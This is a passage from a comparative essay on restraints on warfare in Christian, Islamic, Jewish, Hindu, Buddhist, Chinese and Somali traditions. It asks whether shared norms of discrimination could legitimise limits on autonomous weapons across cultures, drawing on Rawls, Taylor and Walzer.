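# Shared restraints on war across classical traditions, and what they imply for autonomous weapons

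## The classical traditions and the weapons now in dispute

Religious and philosophical traditions in Europe, Asia and Africa have long set limits on how people may fight a war. Christian theologians, Muslim jurists, rabbis, the poets of the Sanskrit epics, Buddhist teachers, Chinese philosophers and Somali elders all considered such limits, most of them many centuries before the first Geneva Convention of 1864. Scholars now compare these limits with modern law and with one another. The comparison has a practical use because governments disagree about what rules are needed for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without anyone approving that particular attack. A rule may command wider respect if people in many cultures can find grounds for it in their own traditions.

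Suppose a treaty banned weapons from attacking a person unless a human had first judged that person to be a fighter. A Catholic theologian would have to defend the rule from Augustine and Aquinas, a Muslim jurist from the Islamic law of war, a Hindu scholar from the Mahabharata, and a Confucian from Mencius. Could all four do it without borrowing one another's premises? None of the classical authors knew of a machine that chooses targets, so each defender would have to argue from older rules about killing and the reasons behind them. Samuel White, who edits a series of books on historical laws of war, asks the general form of the question in the *Laws of Yesterday's Wars Symposium*, a series on Articles of War, a blog from the US military academy at West Point: "how international is international humanitarian law?"

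### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) gives nearly the same definition, based on a person's place in the "loop" of decisions. A pistol does nothing until someone pulls the trigger, so the person is in the loop. With a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot at a target a person has chosen, the person is on the loop. Once an autonomous weapon is running, the person is out of the loop.

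The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that ships still carried in 2025 as a last defence against incoming missiles, is one example. In its automatic mode it searches for, tracks and fires on whatever its software classes as a threat, faster than a sailor could follow. It first went to sea in 1980, so a weapon can meet the definition without recent artificial intelligence. Much of the present dispute concerns weapons that would target people and vehicles in the same way, using computer vision instead of radar.

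The definition has unclear boundaries. A commander who switches on an automatic sentry gun, which then fires at anything that moves in its zone, can also switch it off, and so might count as being on the loop. *Warfare* treats the difference between on-the-loop and autonomous weapons as one of degree, but still counts the sentry gun as autonomous because it both selects and attacks its targets. That seems right for most purposes, though it means that two weapons with the same label can differ greatly in how far they allow a person to intervene.

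A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought one, the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, for its operational headquarters. The software merges satellite images and other data and helps staff find and assess possible targets. Formally, a person still makes the decision, but it is less clear how much human judgment remains when an officer has only seconds for each proposal. Decision-support systems therefore belong in the same discussion as autonomous weapons.

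### The vocabulary of the law of war

Lawyers and ethicists divide the norms of war in two. *Jus ad bellum* covers when someone may start a war, and *jus in bello* covers how people may fight once it is under way. International humanitarian law is the modern law of *jus in bello*. As Bartles-Smith, Crosby and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reducing Suffering During Conflict*, its core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified, and their Additional Protocols. Customary law, meaning practice that states treat as binding, makes up the rest.

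Four terms recur throughout. Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, is the norm that fighters may attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality is the norm that incidental harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain the attacker expects. Precaution is the duty to take practical steps against mistakes, such as checking that a target is military. *Hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight", describes people whom nobody may attack because they have surrendered, have been captured, or are too wounded or sick to fight.

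International humanitarian law does not address who was right to go to war. It gives invading and defending soldiers the same duties and protections. A rule on autonomous weapons falls mainly under this law because it governs a means of fighting. The classical material on conduct in war therefore matters more here than the larger and better-known literature on just causes.

Classical authors seldom made this distinction. Bemporad (2009), in *Norms of war in Judaism*, points out that the Jewish tradition does not use the two Latin categories, though many of its discussions run parallel to them. Early Islamic works covered war, treaties and the immunity of envoys together, according to *Exploring foundational convergence between the Islamic law of armed conflict* (2021). Sorting old texts under modern headings helps modern readers find things, but it can make the texts look more alike than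 they are.

### The traditions and their texts

Christian thought on just war developed over twelve centuries and has no founding code. Augustine, a North African bishop who died in 430, left scattered remarks in letters and polemics. Gratian gathered many of them into his collection of church law, the *Decretum*, around 1140, and Thomas Aquinas treated war in a short question of his *Summa theologiae* in the 1270s. Francisco de Vitoria lectured on the law of war at Salamanca in 1539 with Spain's conquests in the Americas in view, and Hugo Grotius published *The Law of War and Peace* in 1625. Augustine and Aquinas wrote for Christian rulers and soldiers who worried about sin, while Vitoria and Grotius claimed to describe duties that all peoples share. Drawing on the historian James Turner Johnson, Kelsay (2010) notes in *Just War Jihad and the Study of Comparative Ethics* that premodern writers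 put right authority first among the conditions for a just war, while modern writers emphasize just cause. Because of these changes, anyone who appeals to "the just war tradition" has to specify which period they mean.

*Siyar* is the branch of Islamic law that covers war and dealings with other powers, and it consists of rulings on cases. Muslim jurists developed it from the eighth century onward. *Islamic law and international humanitarian law* (Al-Dawoody 2017) lists their main sources as the Qur'an, the example of the Prophet Muhammad and the precedents of the early Islamic state. Muslims must obey the rules as an act of worship, whether or not the enemy reciprocates. The state never codified the rules, and individual jurists contradicted one another, some leaning towards humanity and others towards the need to win. Al-Dawoody counts this as one of the main obstacles to restraining war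 through Islamic law today, because an armed group can often find a classical opinion that suits it.

The most celebrated early author on *siyar* is Muhammad al-Shaybani (about 750 to 805), of the Hanafi school, one of the four schools of Sunni law. Bashir, in *Islamic International Law*, argues that nobody matched his contribution to the field until Grotius. Scholars read al-Shaybani's large book on the subject through the commentary of a later jurist, al-Sarakhsi. Majid Khadduri's English translation, *The Islamic law of nations* (1966), is of a different work. Allain, in *Khadduri as gatekeeper of the Islamic Law of Nations*, finds that Khadduri's presentation of al-Shaybani differs from that in a 1998 translation of a shorter book. Anyone describing al-Shaybani's views should therefore name the book they are drawing on.

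Jewish law on war starts from Deuteronomy 20, which many scholars date to around the seventh century BCE. It contains exemptions from service, an offer of peace before a siege and a ban on felling fruit trees. The rabbis took it up in the Mishnah, around 200 CE, and then in the Talmuds. Their discussion is in a tractate on suspected adulteresses because they were listing speeches that a priest must give in Hebrew, including the address before battle. Maimonides gathered the scattered remarks in a part of his law code, the Mishneh Torah, that was written in Egypt in about 1176 to 1178, according to Sefaria's *About This Text*. Jacob, in *War and terrorism in Jewish law*, calls this the only discussion of war in Jewish legal literature until recent Israeli work. Other codifiers left the subject out because it had no practical use without a Jewish state, but Maimonides, Jacob adds, wanted a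 system that a future state could use.

So the rules addressed an Israelite army that no longer existed and a future Jewish king. Bemporad calls rabbinic discussion of war before the twentieth century "purely theoretical". American Jewish University's *Jewish Contributions to Creating an Ethic of War* describes Jewish thought on war by people with the power to wage it as "either very old or very new". The tradition is now in use again. When the philosopher Asa Kasher drafted the Israeli military's code of ethics, he named the tradition of the Jewish people among its sources.

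Hindu texts on war belong to several genres. The Mahabharata, composed between about 400 BCE and 400 CE, is an epic of some 80,000 verses about a war between two sets of cousins. *Charting Hinduism's rules of armed conflict* (Balkaran and Dorn 2022) takes it as the main source for *dharma-yuddha*, war fought by the rules of righteous conduct. The law codes, of which Manu's (roughly 200 BCE to 200 CE) is the best known, set out the duties of each caste, including those of kings and warriors. The main dissenting text is the Arthashastra, a manual of statecraft attributed to Kautilya, which Balkaran and Dorn connect with *kuta-yuddha*, treacherous war. In the epics, only *kshatriyas*, the warrior caste, have the right to fight, so the rules of combat did not address everyone.

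Scholars dispute how much authority these books still have. The political scientist Valerie Morkevicius has written that most Hindus base their practice on the lives of medieval and modern saints. Balkaran and Dorn disagree, writing that people throughout the Hindu world invoke the epics "at every turn". The case made by the defender in Delhi depends on Balkaran and Dorn being right.

Buddhism is unusual in having almost no law of war. The Buddha resisted laying down rules for fighting, and Andrew Bartles-Smith accepts in the ICRC's *Buddhism's psycho-ethics of non-harm and restraint* that Buddhism therefore has no developed just war theory and little explicit guidance for soldiers. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war.) The relevant teaching is scattered through the Pali Canon, which monks in Sri Lanka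 wrote down around the first century BCE, stories of the Buddha's earlier lives, and later Indian works of the Mahayana branch. One of these later works, the *Noble Discourse of the Truth-Teller*, from the fourth to sixth century CE, contains advice for a king who has tried to avoid a war and failed. Monks and lay people face different expectations. A monk of the Theravada branch may not normally even watch a battle, while a lay ruler has subjects to protect. The sanction for wrongdoing is karma, and its weight depends mainly on the intention behind the act.

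Chinese thinkers wrote mostly as advisers to rulers, during the centuries of interstate war before the empire's unification in 221 BCE. *The Tianxia System and the Search for a Common Ground* (Frettingham and Hwang, 2018) surveys three schools. Confucians such as Mencius and Xunzi held that only a true king, who had Heaven's mandate through his care for the people, had the right to wage war. Mozi, active from the late fifth to the early fourth century BCE, judged wars by their benefit and harm to everyone affected, and helped small states resist large ones. Daoists, whose chief text is the *Daodejing*, regarded all war as a loss and accepted it only in self-defence. There were also military writers, above all Sunzi, whose *Art of War* some scholars read as a Daoist book.

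Frettingham and Hwang's survey is almost entirely about who may start a war and why. On conduct, they report little beyond a Daoist concern to avoid needless violence. The defender in Beijing would therefore have little to cite on conduct. In Cairo the problem would be the reverse, since Al-Dawoody notes that many Western specialists think the classical jurists wrote in great detail on conduct but neglected the grounds for war.

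African customary codes form many traditions, and their written record is the thinnest of those compared here. The best documented is the Somali *Bir Ma Geydo*, "those spared from the spear", the part of customary law that names the people fighters must not harm. Elders interpreted it, poets preserved the memory of breaches, and the offender's whole clan shared the cost of compensation. The ICRC and its Somali partner society published a compilation in 1997, mainly from northern groups. The lawyer Ayan Abdirashid Ali has since added interviews from southern communities, as she reports in Articles of War's *Somali Traditions of Restraint* (2026). Articles of War's *South Sudanese Laws of War* also rests partly on interviews with chiefs and former fighters. Such interviews can establish what people now hold their custom to be, but it is hard to tell from them how old the custom is or how much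 of it came from missionaries, mosques or Red Cross training.

### What each kind of text can prove

When al-Shaybani or Maimonides rules that a commander must do something, the ruling shows what a trained jurist held to be obligatory, but not whether any commander did it. Maimonides had no Jewish commander to follow his rulings, and a sceptic can fairly object that rules are easy to write when nobody has to fight under them. Legal manuals are still very useful here because they contain definite rulings, often with reasons that a later jurist can extend to a new weapon.

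In the Mahabharata, an epic, the two armies agree on rules before the battle, and then both sides break them. Near the end, the hero Bhima wins a duel by smashing his enemy's thighs with a mace, a blow that the rules of mace-fighting forbid. Krishna, a god in human form, defends him, but Krishna's own brother is so disgusted that he has to be held back, and then leaves. It is inadequate to quote only the agreement, which looks a good deal like the Geneva Conventions, or only the fighting, in which the winners cheat with divine approval. The scene is strong evidence that the poets expected their audience to know the rule and be troubled by the breach, but weak evidence that the rule had no exceptions. This limits how far the epic can support an absolute ban on autonomous weapons.

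Advice to rulers raises another difficulty because the adviser's reasons may be prudential. Two passages can recommend the same restraint for different reasons, and so have quite different implications for drones. Sunzi warned generals against assaulting walled cities because a siege takes months and kills many of the attacker's men. If that is the whole reason, the restraint lapses when attackers can take cities with less delay and fewer deaths on their own side, as cheap unmanned weapons allow. Mozi also argued from the losses war causes, but he counted those on both sides, so his objection still applies to a technology that spares only the attacker.

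Unlike a manual or an epic, a Somali poem that shames a named clan for killing someone under protection is evidence that people treated the norm as binding and punished its breach, at least with disgrace. The surviving poems are selective evidence, because poets chose which wrongs to record and later reciters chose which poems to keep.

The traditions also did not develop independently. Christians inherited Deuteronomy. Buddhist accounts of reluctant kings adapt methods from the Arthashastra, as Bartles-Smith and colleagues report from the work of Tsunehiko Sugiki. The ICRC describes much of the Somali code as in accord with Islamic teaching. Some writers see a further link. Farhad Malekian, quoted in *Exploring foundational convergence between the Islamic law of armed conflict*, holds that Vitoria and Grotius both benefited from Islamic law, but his evidence is circumstantial. Vitoria was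 educated in Spain, and Grotius studied some Islamic law. Where two traditions share a source, their agreement is weaker evidence that people reached the same rule independently.

Several of these comparisons have ties to the ICRC, which paid for Balkaran and Dorn's study, employs Al-Dawoody as a legal adviser and ran the project behind the work on Buddhism. It openly aims to win wider respect for the law. That aim most clearly affects its collection of African customs, the *Tool on African Traditions and the Preservation of Humanity in Warfare*, which began in 2021 with eleven practices and grew in 2025 to cover more of the continent. The compilers sought traditions that match existing legal obligations, which excluded any custom that clashed with the Geneva Conventions. The collection can therefore show that matching customs existed, but not how typical they were. Tamalin Bolus and Sarah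 Jean Mabeza, who have worked on the Tool, accept in *African Traditions and the Preservation of Humanity during Warfare* (Articles of War, 2026) that some of the criticism of it is valid.

None of this makes the findings false, and the same scholars also report differences. Balkaran and Dorn, for instance, describe practices that the Hindu epics condemn and modern law permits. When a sponsor hoped for agreement, the differences its research reports probably deserve more trust than the agreements. Frettingham and Hwang go further and argue that searching for common principles in the Chinese material is likely to hide more than it reveals.

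## What convergence means and why it might make a rule legitimate

Whether it matters that a search for common principles hides things depends on what the principles are for. People who hope to rest limits on autonomous weapons on them usually have something like this argument in mind, though few set it out in full:

1. The classical traditions share certain norms about how people may fight.
2. Members of each tradition can endorse those norms for reasons of their own.
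3. Norms that people endorse in this way have a legitimacy that norms from a single culture lack.
4. The shared norms imply constraints on autonomous weapons.

The conclusion is that the constraints on autonomous weapons have the same wide legitimacy as the norms behind them. That inference is uncertain, because people can endorse a norm without endorsing everything others think follows from it. A jurist who holds that fighters must spare noncombatants may deny that this rules out autonomous weapons, if he expects them to spare noncombatants more reliably than frightened soldiers do. For the constraints to have the same legitimacy, members of each tradition would therefore have to accept them as well as the older norms.

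### Principles, rules and verdicts

Convergence is agreement between traditions on a norm. People can agree on a principle ("spare the weak"), a specific rule ("do not kill women, children or the old") or the verdict in a particular case ("last night's strike on a barracks was wrong"). Agreement usually shrinks as the norm gets more specific.

Hardly any tradition rejects the principle of sparing the weak. Even some versions of *bushido*, the code of the Japanese samurai, emphasised compassion towards the less powerful, according to Trew's *This is who we are* (2025), an article on teaching the law of war to soldiers. But in this case the principle came with no reliable rule. Trew adds that samurai often did nothing to protect noncombatants near a battle, and had the right to kill social inferiors who insulted them.

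Where traditions have rules about whom not to attack, the rules overlap but differ. Balkaran and Dorn's list of people whom warriors in the Mahabharata must not fight includes women, children, the aged and the disabled, but also brahmins (the priestly caste), the grieving, the weary, and anyone asleep or eating. The usual Muslim list, as Kelsay gives it in *Just War Jihad and the Study of Comparative Ethics*, includes women, children, the old, the lame and religious specialists. Modern law protects civilians whatever their age or sex, but protects soldiers only once they are *hors de combat*, so a soldier who is asleep or eating remains a lawful target.

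Modern law permits a night strike that kills sleeping soldiers, some of them women. The epic's rules forbid it both because the victims are asleep and because some are women. The poets treat the warrior Ashvatthaman's slaughter of sleeping men at the end of the great war as one of the worst crimes in the story. People within one tradition also disagree about particular cases. The Egyptian scholar Yusuf al-Qaradawi held that Islam forbids the direct and intentional killing of noncombatants. But Kelsay reports that he wanted a debate on whether the American and allied civilians overseeing construction projects in occupied Iraq counted as noncombatants.

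Even the word "weak" can mean different things. When the wheel of Karna's chariot sinks into the ground in the Mahabharata, he tells his enemy Arjuna to wait while he frees it, because no hero strikes an opponent who is unready. Karna is one of the strongest men on the field, and is weak only because the fight has become uneven. Modern law has no such rule. Balkaran and Dorn point out that a fighter jet may attack a sniper. A drone that hunts a man on foot would break the epic's rule even if the man were a soldier and the drone never hit anyone else. Few governments would sign a treaty containing that rule, since it would forbid much of what modern armies do.

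Some agreement remains, however. Children appear on both the Hindu and the Muslim lists, and modern law also protects them unless they take part in the fighting. Agreement on this rule, and probably on many verdicts as well, could therefore support a ban on weapons that cannot distinguish a child from a soldier.

Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for applying old norms to a new weapon. *Norms of war in cross-religious perspective* (Reichberg, Turner and Popovski 2009), the closing chapter of a book on war in the world's religions, found wide acceptance of proportionality in the use of force but no common verdict on nuclear weapons. Catholic teaching at the time allowed a limited strategy of deterrence so long as nuclear states worked towards disarmament. Shia teaching ruled out even possession, while some Hindu authors allowed use as a last resort. Pope Francis condemned possession too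 in 2017, so a tradition's verdict can also change while the norm behind it stays the same. Anyone who expects the traditions to agree on autonomous weapons needs to explain why they would, given that they disagreed about nuclear weapons.

### Agreeing for different reasons

*Political Liberalism* (1993), by John Rawls, gives the standard account of how each tradition can endorse a shared norm for its own reasons. Rawls asked how citizens of one democracy could live under the same basic principles when they disagree about God and the good life. He proposed that they work out the principles as fair terms of cooperation, without relying on any one worldview, and that each citizen then fit the principles into his or her own beliefs. He called the result an overlapping consensus and contrasted it with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it lacks the strength to do better.

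A government that backs limits on autonomous weapons because its rival has better ones has entered a truce, and will probably leave it when its own weapons catch up. An overlapping consensus would require moral reasons that still hold when the military balance changes. It would also require a rule that people can defend without mentioning karma or the image of God, for instance by appealing to the safety of civilians. Frettingham and Hwang, citing the philosopher Michael Barnhart, object that Rawls's version already requires everyone to accept a liberal understanding of the self. Someone who thinks of people first as sons, ministers or subjects would have to set that view aside before the reasoning starts.

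The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor asked only for agreement on norms, with each civilisation justifying them from its own deepest beliefs. His *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996), a paper for a workshop in Bangkok, adapted Rawls's idea to relations between civilisations. In the version published in Dissent as *A World Consensus on Human Rights?*, he wrote that people would share the norms "while disagreeing on why they were the right norms", and could accept that disagreement. A Catholic and a Hindu could thus support the same rule on autonomous weapons without accepting each other's reasons. The Catholic might support it because someone must answer to God for each killing, and the Hindu because undue suffering that a warrior inflicts returns to him through karma.

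Different reasons lead to different rules in marginal cases. Suppose a Catholic objects to a drone swarm because nobody answers for its killings, and a Hindu objects because a man on foot has no chance against it. Both can sign the same ban. If the army then adds an operator who approves every shot, the Catholic may be satisfied, but the Hindu's objection remains. A consensus of Taylor's kind is therefore most secure for the cases its members had in mind when they agreed, and a fast-changing technology will keep producing others.

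It is hard to check whether agreement is "unforced", as Taylor requires. The historian James Turner Johnson asked in 1991 whether the worldwide acceptance of the law of war reflected a global consensus or continuing Western dominance. Frettingham and Hwang report that he leaned towards dominance but concluded that nobody had done enough comparative work to know. If weaker states accepted the law partly because stronger ones expected it, their signatures are poor evidence of what their own traditions support. The same doubt would apply to a treaty on autonomous weapons, whether the pressure to sign came from the West or from Beijing.

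Michael Walzer's *Thick and Thin* (1994) gives the most modest account. He recalls watching people march through Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice", and knowing at once what they meant, although he did not share their history or their detailed ideas of either. Walzer calls the full morality that people learn in a particular society "thick", and the minimum that strangers can recognise in one another's moralities "thin". He expected the thin minimum to consist mostly of prohibitions, such as those on murder and torture. He thought that people begin with thick moralities and discover the overlap at moments of crisis, rather than starting from the thin minimum and building on it.

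Walzer's account of convergence requires people in Cairo and Beijing to recognise the same wrong when they see footage of a drone killing a man with his hands raised, and they very likely would. That agreement supports a ban on such killings, by drones or by anyone else, but it does not settle how long an operator must look at a screen before approving a strike. Agreement is easy to find on Walzer's account because he expects little from it, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would need agreement on rather more than this.

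### What the agreement is supposed to add

Agreement between traditions might contribute to a norm's legitimacy in at least three ways. It might be evidence that the norm is right, make the norm acceptable to the people it binds, or move those people to obey it. Someone can believe one of these claims while doubting the others.

If witnesses who have never met give the same account, they probably saw the same thing. Agreement among traditions can be evidence for a norm in the same way, but its strength depends on how many of the traditions are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each tradition had an even chance of adopting a norm whether or not the norm was right. Seven independent traditions would all adopt it by chance one time in 128. If some had borrowed the norm from others, so that only three were independent, full agreement would occur by chance one time in eight.

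Shared rules can also have explanations other than luck. Bartles-Smith (2022), in *Religion and international humanitarian law*, accepts that traditions have influenced one another and that features common to all wars lead to similar solutions, though he also credits a moral psychology that all humans share. If armies everywhere spare captives because each wants its own men back, the norm is useful, but its spread is weak evidence that it is right. People in many premodern societies also agreed that victors could enslave captives, and few people now would treat that agreement as evidence that slavery was right.

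Whether people accept a rule depends much less on its history. A Muslim who obeys a rule because he finds it in the Qur'an has accepted it, whether or not Jews had the same rule earlier. Red Cross researchers stress this benefit most. Bartles-Smith, who led the ICRC's project on religion, calls humanitarian law "an essentially Western institution" by design, and argues that work with other traditions can counter the perception that it consists of "Western rules". Trew, a legal adviser at the British Red Cross, likewise hopes that people who distrust rules from the global North will accept norms they recognise as home-grown.

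Every state has already ratified the Geneva Conventions, so convergence adds most to a rule's legitimacy where ratification does not settle the matter. This can happen, for example, when an armed group rejects the authority of the state it is fighting, or when governments still disagree over a new rule, such as one on autonomous weapons.

Reichberg and colleagues hold that shared religious principles give international norms their legitimacy across cultures, and that those norms "return the favour" by vindicating the moderates in each religion. That may well describe how influence works, but as a justification it risks being circular. If researchers identify the moderates by their agreement with the law, they cannot count that agreement as independent support for the law.

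Reichberg and colleagues think secular rules can be perfectly clear and still fail to motivate people, because the rules have little connection with the stories and duties that believers grew up with. The ICRC's *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018) similarly found that norms are more likely to hold when soldiers treat them as part of who they are. Frettingham and Hwang reply that whatever all traditions share will be too abstract to motivate people until someone puts it back into a particular set of stories and duties, and that doing so brings back the differences between traditions. This objection is strong against a bare common code but weaker against Taylor's proposal, under which a Muslim soldier would learn the rule from Islamic sources in the first place.

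Autonomous weapons also limit this benefit because, once a weapon is selecting its own targets, no soldier's conscience can stop the attack at that moment. Any motive for restraint has to influence the engineers, commanders and government ministers who decide earlier to build and use the weapon, but most religious teaching on conduct in war addresses the person doing the fighting.

### Testing the claim that the traditions agree

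Large traditions contain support for almost every position, so a comparison depends on who picks the passages. Reichberg and colleagues list several ideas that recur across religions: force may be used to protect innocent third parties; a wronged party should air its grievances before fighting; and fighters should keep promises even to enemies, treat prisoners humanely, and avoid directly targeting noncombatants or using especially cruel means of warfare. They also concede that all religious texts contain passages that conflict with these ideas, and that believers often regard moderation as just one interpretation among many.

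Balkaran and Dorn also acknowledge inconsistencies in their material. The Mahabharata and the law code of Manu condemn poisoned weapons, but the Rig Veda, the oldest of the Hindu scriptures, permits them. Krishna repeatedly urges warriors to break the rules of combat. Balkaran and Dorn suggest that he is perhaps following a higher set of rules, which would make his breaches "divine exceptions". On that reading the rules still bind human beings, though the text allows other readings.

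Trew endorses the ethicist Shannon French's recommendation to preserve from old warrior codes only what fits the values of today's armed forces, and adds that instructors should promote only norms that meet or exceed the standard of modern law. This selection is sensible for training soldiers, but it is a poor test of whether the traditions agree with the law because, like the ICRC's collection of African customs, it leaves out the disagreements in advance. Bartles-Smith warns against cherry-picking religious texts for endorsements, and thinks that open argument about the differences does more good than superficial consensus. Trew also asks instructors to be honest about what past armies did.

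Anachronism is harder to spot than selective quotation, because the quotations may be accurate. Balkaran and Dorn name proportionality among the values that classical Hinduism shares with modern law. In modern law, proportionality means weighing harm to civilians against military gain. In the epics it means, among other things, that chariot warriors should fight only chariot warriors. An army could follow that rule and still harm nearby villagers. Balkaran and Dorn do say that the Hindu norm differs, and describe it as going beyond the modern one.

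The names of the traditions raise the same problem. The British in early nineteenth-century India coined "Hinduism" for what Balkaran and Dorn call a complex network of traditions, and Bartles-Smith notes that "religion" itself is in some respects a modern Western idea. Comparison is still possible, since a good deal of ordinary history faces the same difficulty. Kelsay points out that a modern historian also has to translate the concerns of medieval Christians for today's readers. A practical safeguard is to drop the labels and ask about acts. One can ask a Hindu, a Muslim and a modern lawyer whether an archer may shoot at a man hiding among children, without assuming that any of them has a concept of proportionality.

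Traditions whose principles look alike can still answer that sort of question differently. Reichberg and colleagues report that Islamic jurisprudence permits attacks on combatants who have taken shelter among women and children. They also describe a qualification to the Israeli military's code, by which a state's duty to minimise deaths among its own noncombatants comes before its duty to those on the other side. Both positions keep the principle of protecting noncombatants, but a designer would have to build a targeting system differently to follow each one.

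Fewer of the traditions are independent than it seems, because some share origins or have influenced one another. Buddhism and Jainism emerged from the same movement of ascetic renunciation that produced the Hindu Upanishads, so the Hindu and Buddhist ideals of non-violence have a common root. A cautious count might put Judaism, Christianity and Islam in one family, the Indian traditions in another and the Chinese in a third, with African customs divided between independent cases and those shaped by Islam, such as the Somali one. The core norms of modern law also took root in religious thought, "Christianity especially", as Reichberg and colleagues put it, so the law is not a neutral standard, and comparing Christian teaching with it partly means comparing Christianity with itself.

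Who speaks for a tradition can decide the outcome of a dialogue between traditions. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Unforced Consensus and Dialogue Modes of Human Rights Understanding* (1997), a comment on Taylor's proposal, ends by asking who the partners in the dialogue should be. Among the Muslim thinkers Kelsay surveyed in 2010, those closest to Western views were democrats who supported constitutional government and international human rights, and he judged them marginal. A consensus with them would be easy to reach but would commit few other Muslims.

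Al-Qaradawi is a more useful witness because he had no obvious wish to please Western lawyers. He wanted government by divine law, as al-Qaeda did, and thought fighting occupation in Israel and Iraq was justified, yet he denounced the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the later bombings in Madrid and London. His objections, made on Islamic grounds, therefore count for more than a liberal's would. His case also suggests a reasonable standard for the whole argument. Even if no one person speaks for a tradition, it is enough that people with standing in it, including some with no sympathy for the result, can derive the norm from sources that other members accept.

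### Whether Chinese and Western ethics of war can share a standard

Some scholars think Chinese thought can easily meet that standard. The political theorist Daniel Bell sees rough agreement that a theory of just war should prohibit conquest while permitting some wars of self-defence and humanitarian intervention. If Mencius leads to the same judgements as a theory of human rights, he asks, why not use Mencius in China? Sumner Twiss and Jonathan Chan compare the punitive expeditions that Confucians allowed against tyrants with modern humanitarian intervention. Ted Gong adds that China has already accepted Western standards through its treaty obligations and has ample resources of its own to support them.

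Frettingham and Hwang describe all these views but reject the approach behind them. They argue that it treats Chinese thought as decoration for conclusions Western philosophers had already reached, and dismisses whatever does not fit as local custom. They find Johnson's more historical approach more promising because it takes cultural differences seriously, but they think it also fails, for two reasons.

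Traditions that share a rule may interpret it differently. Under imperial China's tributary system, whether a cause was just depended on the victim's place in a hierarchy around the emperor. In the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), Korea, Vietnam and the Ryukyu Islands stood nearest the centre, Tibet and Central Asia further out, and "uncivilized people" beyond them. Violence far from the centre might call for no response. A Chinese and an American official could therefore agree that war needs a just cause and still disagree about most actual wars.

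The other reason concerns authority. Every tradition ranks its values, and a norm that is central in one may be marginal in another. A Confucian therefore needs a reason to follow the common ground when it conflicts with something Confucians rank higher. The usual reason given is that it serves peace between civilisations. But the philosopher Zhao Tingyang argues that peace requires replacing the system of sovereign states with *tianxia*, "all under heaven", a hierarchical order under a benevolent centre. Critics such as William Callahan suspect that this would amount to Chinese dominance. Frettingham and Hwang argue that nobody can settle such a dispute from neutral ground, because every plan for peace already belongs to some tradition. They recommend that scholars compare traditions openly from inside one of them, though they admit that this may tempt each side to claim victory.

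Kelsay's general reply to doubts of this kind is that we can identify a difference only against a background of shared concern. Chinese and American writers can disagree about just cause because both are asking when a ruler may go to war. This is correct, and it shows that their views can be compared, but it falls far short of showing that they agree.

A more specific reply is that Frettingham and Hwang's survey hardly covers the conduct of war, which is what a rule on autonomous weapons would govern. They assert that the Chinese outlook also leads to different policies on how to fight, but they give no example. A soldier's duty to spare a child may or may not have depended on how far the child lived from the emperor.

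The problem of authority is more serious for Rawls than for Taylor. Under Taylor's proposal, nobody has to rank the common ground above their own tradition. A Confucian, for example, would follow the rule because Mencius supports it. But the consensus then covers only what Mencius supports, and a Chinese government would be committed to anything further only because it had signed the agreement.

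## Discrimination: who may not be attacked

Most traditions have their own texts on whom an army must leave alone that can contribute to Taylor's common ground, and the Chinese texts contain more on the subject than Frettingham and Hwang's survey suggests. The norm of discrimination governs whom and what fighters may aim at. Proportionality is a separate norm that governs whether they may fire at a lawful target when bystanders will also die.

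Modern law applies the norm by sorting people into combatants and civilians. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If an attacker cannot tell whether someone is a civilian, the First Additional Protocol of 1977 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Classical authors usually named the kinds of people to spare instead, so readers have to infer what they thought about everyone else.

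### Six lists of people to spare

The best-known Islamic list comes from Abu Bakr, Muhammad's first successor, who ruled from 632 to 634. The eighth-century jurist Malik ibn Anas records it in the book on *Jihad* in his legal collection, the *Muwatta*. Abu Bakr gives a commander leaving for Syria ten instructions, including not to kill women, children or "an aged, infirm person". The commander must also leave alone people who have given themselves wholly to God, usually taken to mean monks and hermits. But he must strike with the sword those who have shaved the middle of their heads, apparently another kind of Christian cleric. The historian al-Tabari has a similar speech from 632 that protects old men without requiring them to be infirm, so it covers a fit man of seventy, whom Malik's version might not.

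In Ganguly's translation, *Mahabharata Bhishma Parva*, the epic's two armies agree not to attack chariot drivers, draught animals, men who transport weapons, drummers or conch-blowers. Most of these men would be lawful targets today. A soldier who drives an armoured vehicle or brings up ammunition is a combatant, and the conch-blower's nearest modern equivalent may be a radio operator. Balkaran and Dorn also find protection elsewhere in the epic for foragers, doormen, miners and anyone whose food the warrior has eaten.

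The Peace of God was a movement that bishops in France began in the late tenth century against the private wars of local lords. In 989 a council at Charroux cursed anyone who broke into a church, took a peasant's livestock or struck an unarmed cleric. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council extended security to priests, monks, merchants, and peasants at work on the land. Neither council mentioned women or children as such, though an oath drafted at Beauvais in 1023 covered noblewomen travelling without their husbands.

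The defender in Beijing can cite two Chinese texts. One is the chapter on warfare by Xunzi, the third-century BCE Confucian, titled *Debate on Military Affairs* in an online translation. Xunzi writes that a true king's army does not kill the old and the weak, trample crops or seize people who submit, but it shows no leniency to those who resist. It punishes those who have thrown the people into disorder, not the people themselves, though anyone who shields the guilty also counts as guilty.

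The other text is the *Sima fa*, a military manual from before 221 BCE. The Chinese Text Project's *Si Ma Fa* includes the order that ministers issue as an army enters "the land of the guilty". Soldiers must bring the old and the young home unharmed. They must not treat even men in their prime as enemies unless the men fight back. The manual attributes this order to the worthy kings of the past, so it may be evidence only of an ideal.

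The Somali *Bir Ma Geydo* protects women, children, the old, the sick, men of religion, guests and the envoys clans send to make peace.

| List | People to spare | Likely grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Bakr's instructions | Women, children, the aged and infirm, hermits | Inability to fight, sacred status |
| Agreement in the Mahabharata | Chariot drivers, weapon carriers, drummers, conch-blowers | Social role |
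| Peace of God | Unarmed clergy, later also merchants and peasants | Sacred status, social role |
| Xunzi | The old and the weak, people who submit | Inability to fight, innocence |
| *Sima fa* | The old, the young, men who do not resist | Innocence, usefulness to the victor |
| *Bir Ma Geydo* | Women, children, the old, the sick, men of religion, guests, envoys | Inability to fight, sacred status, social role |

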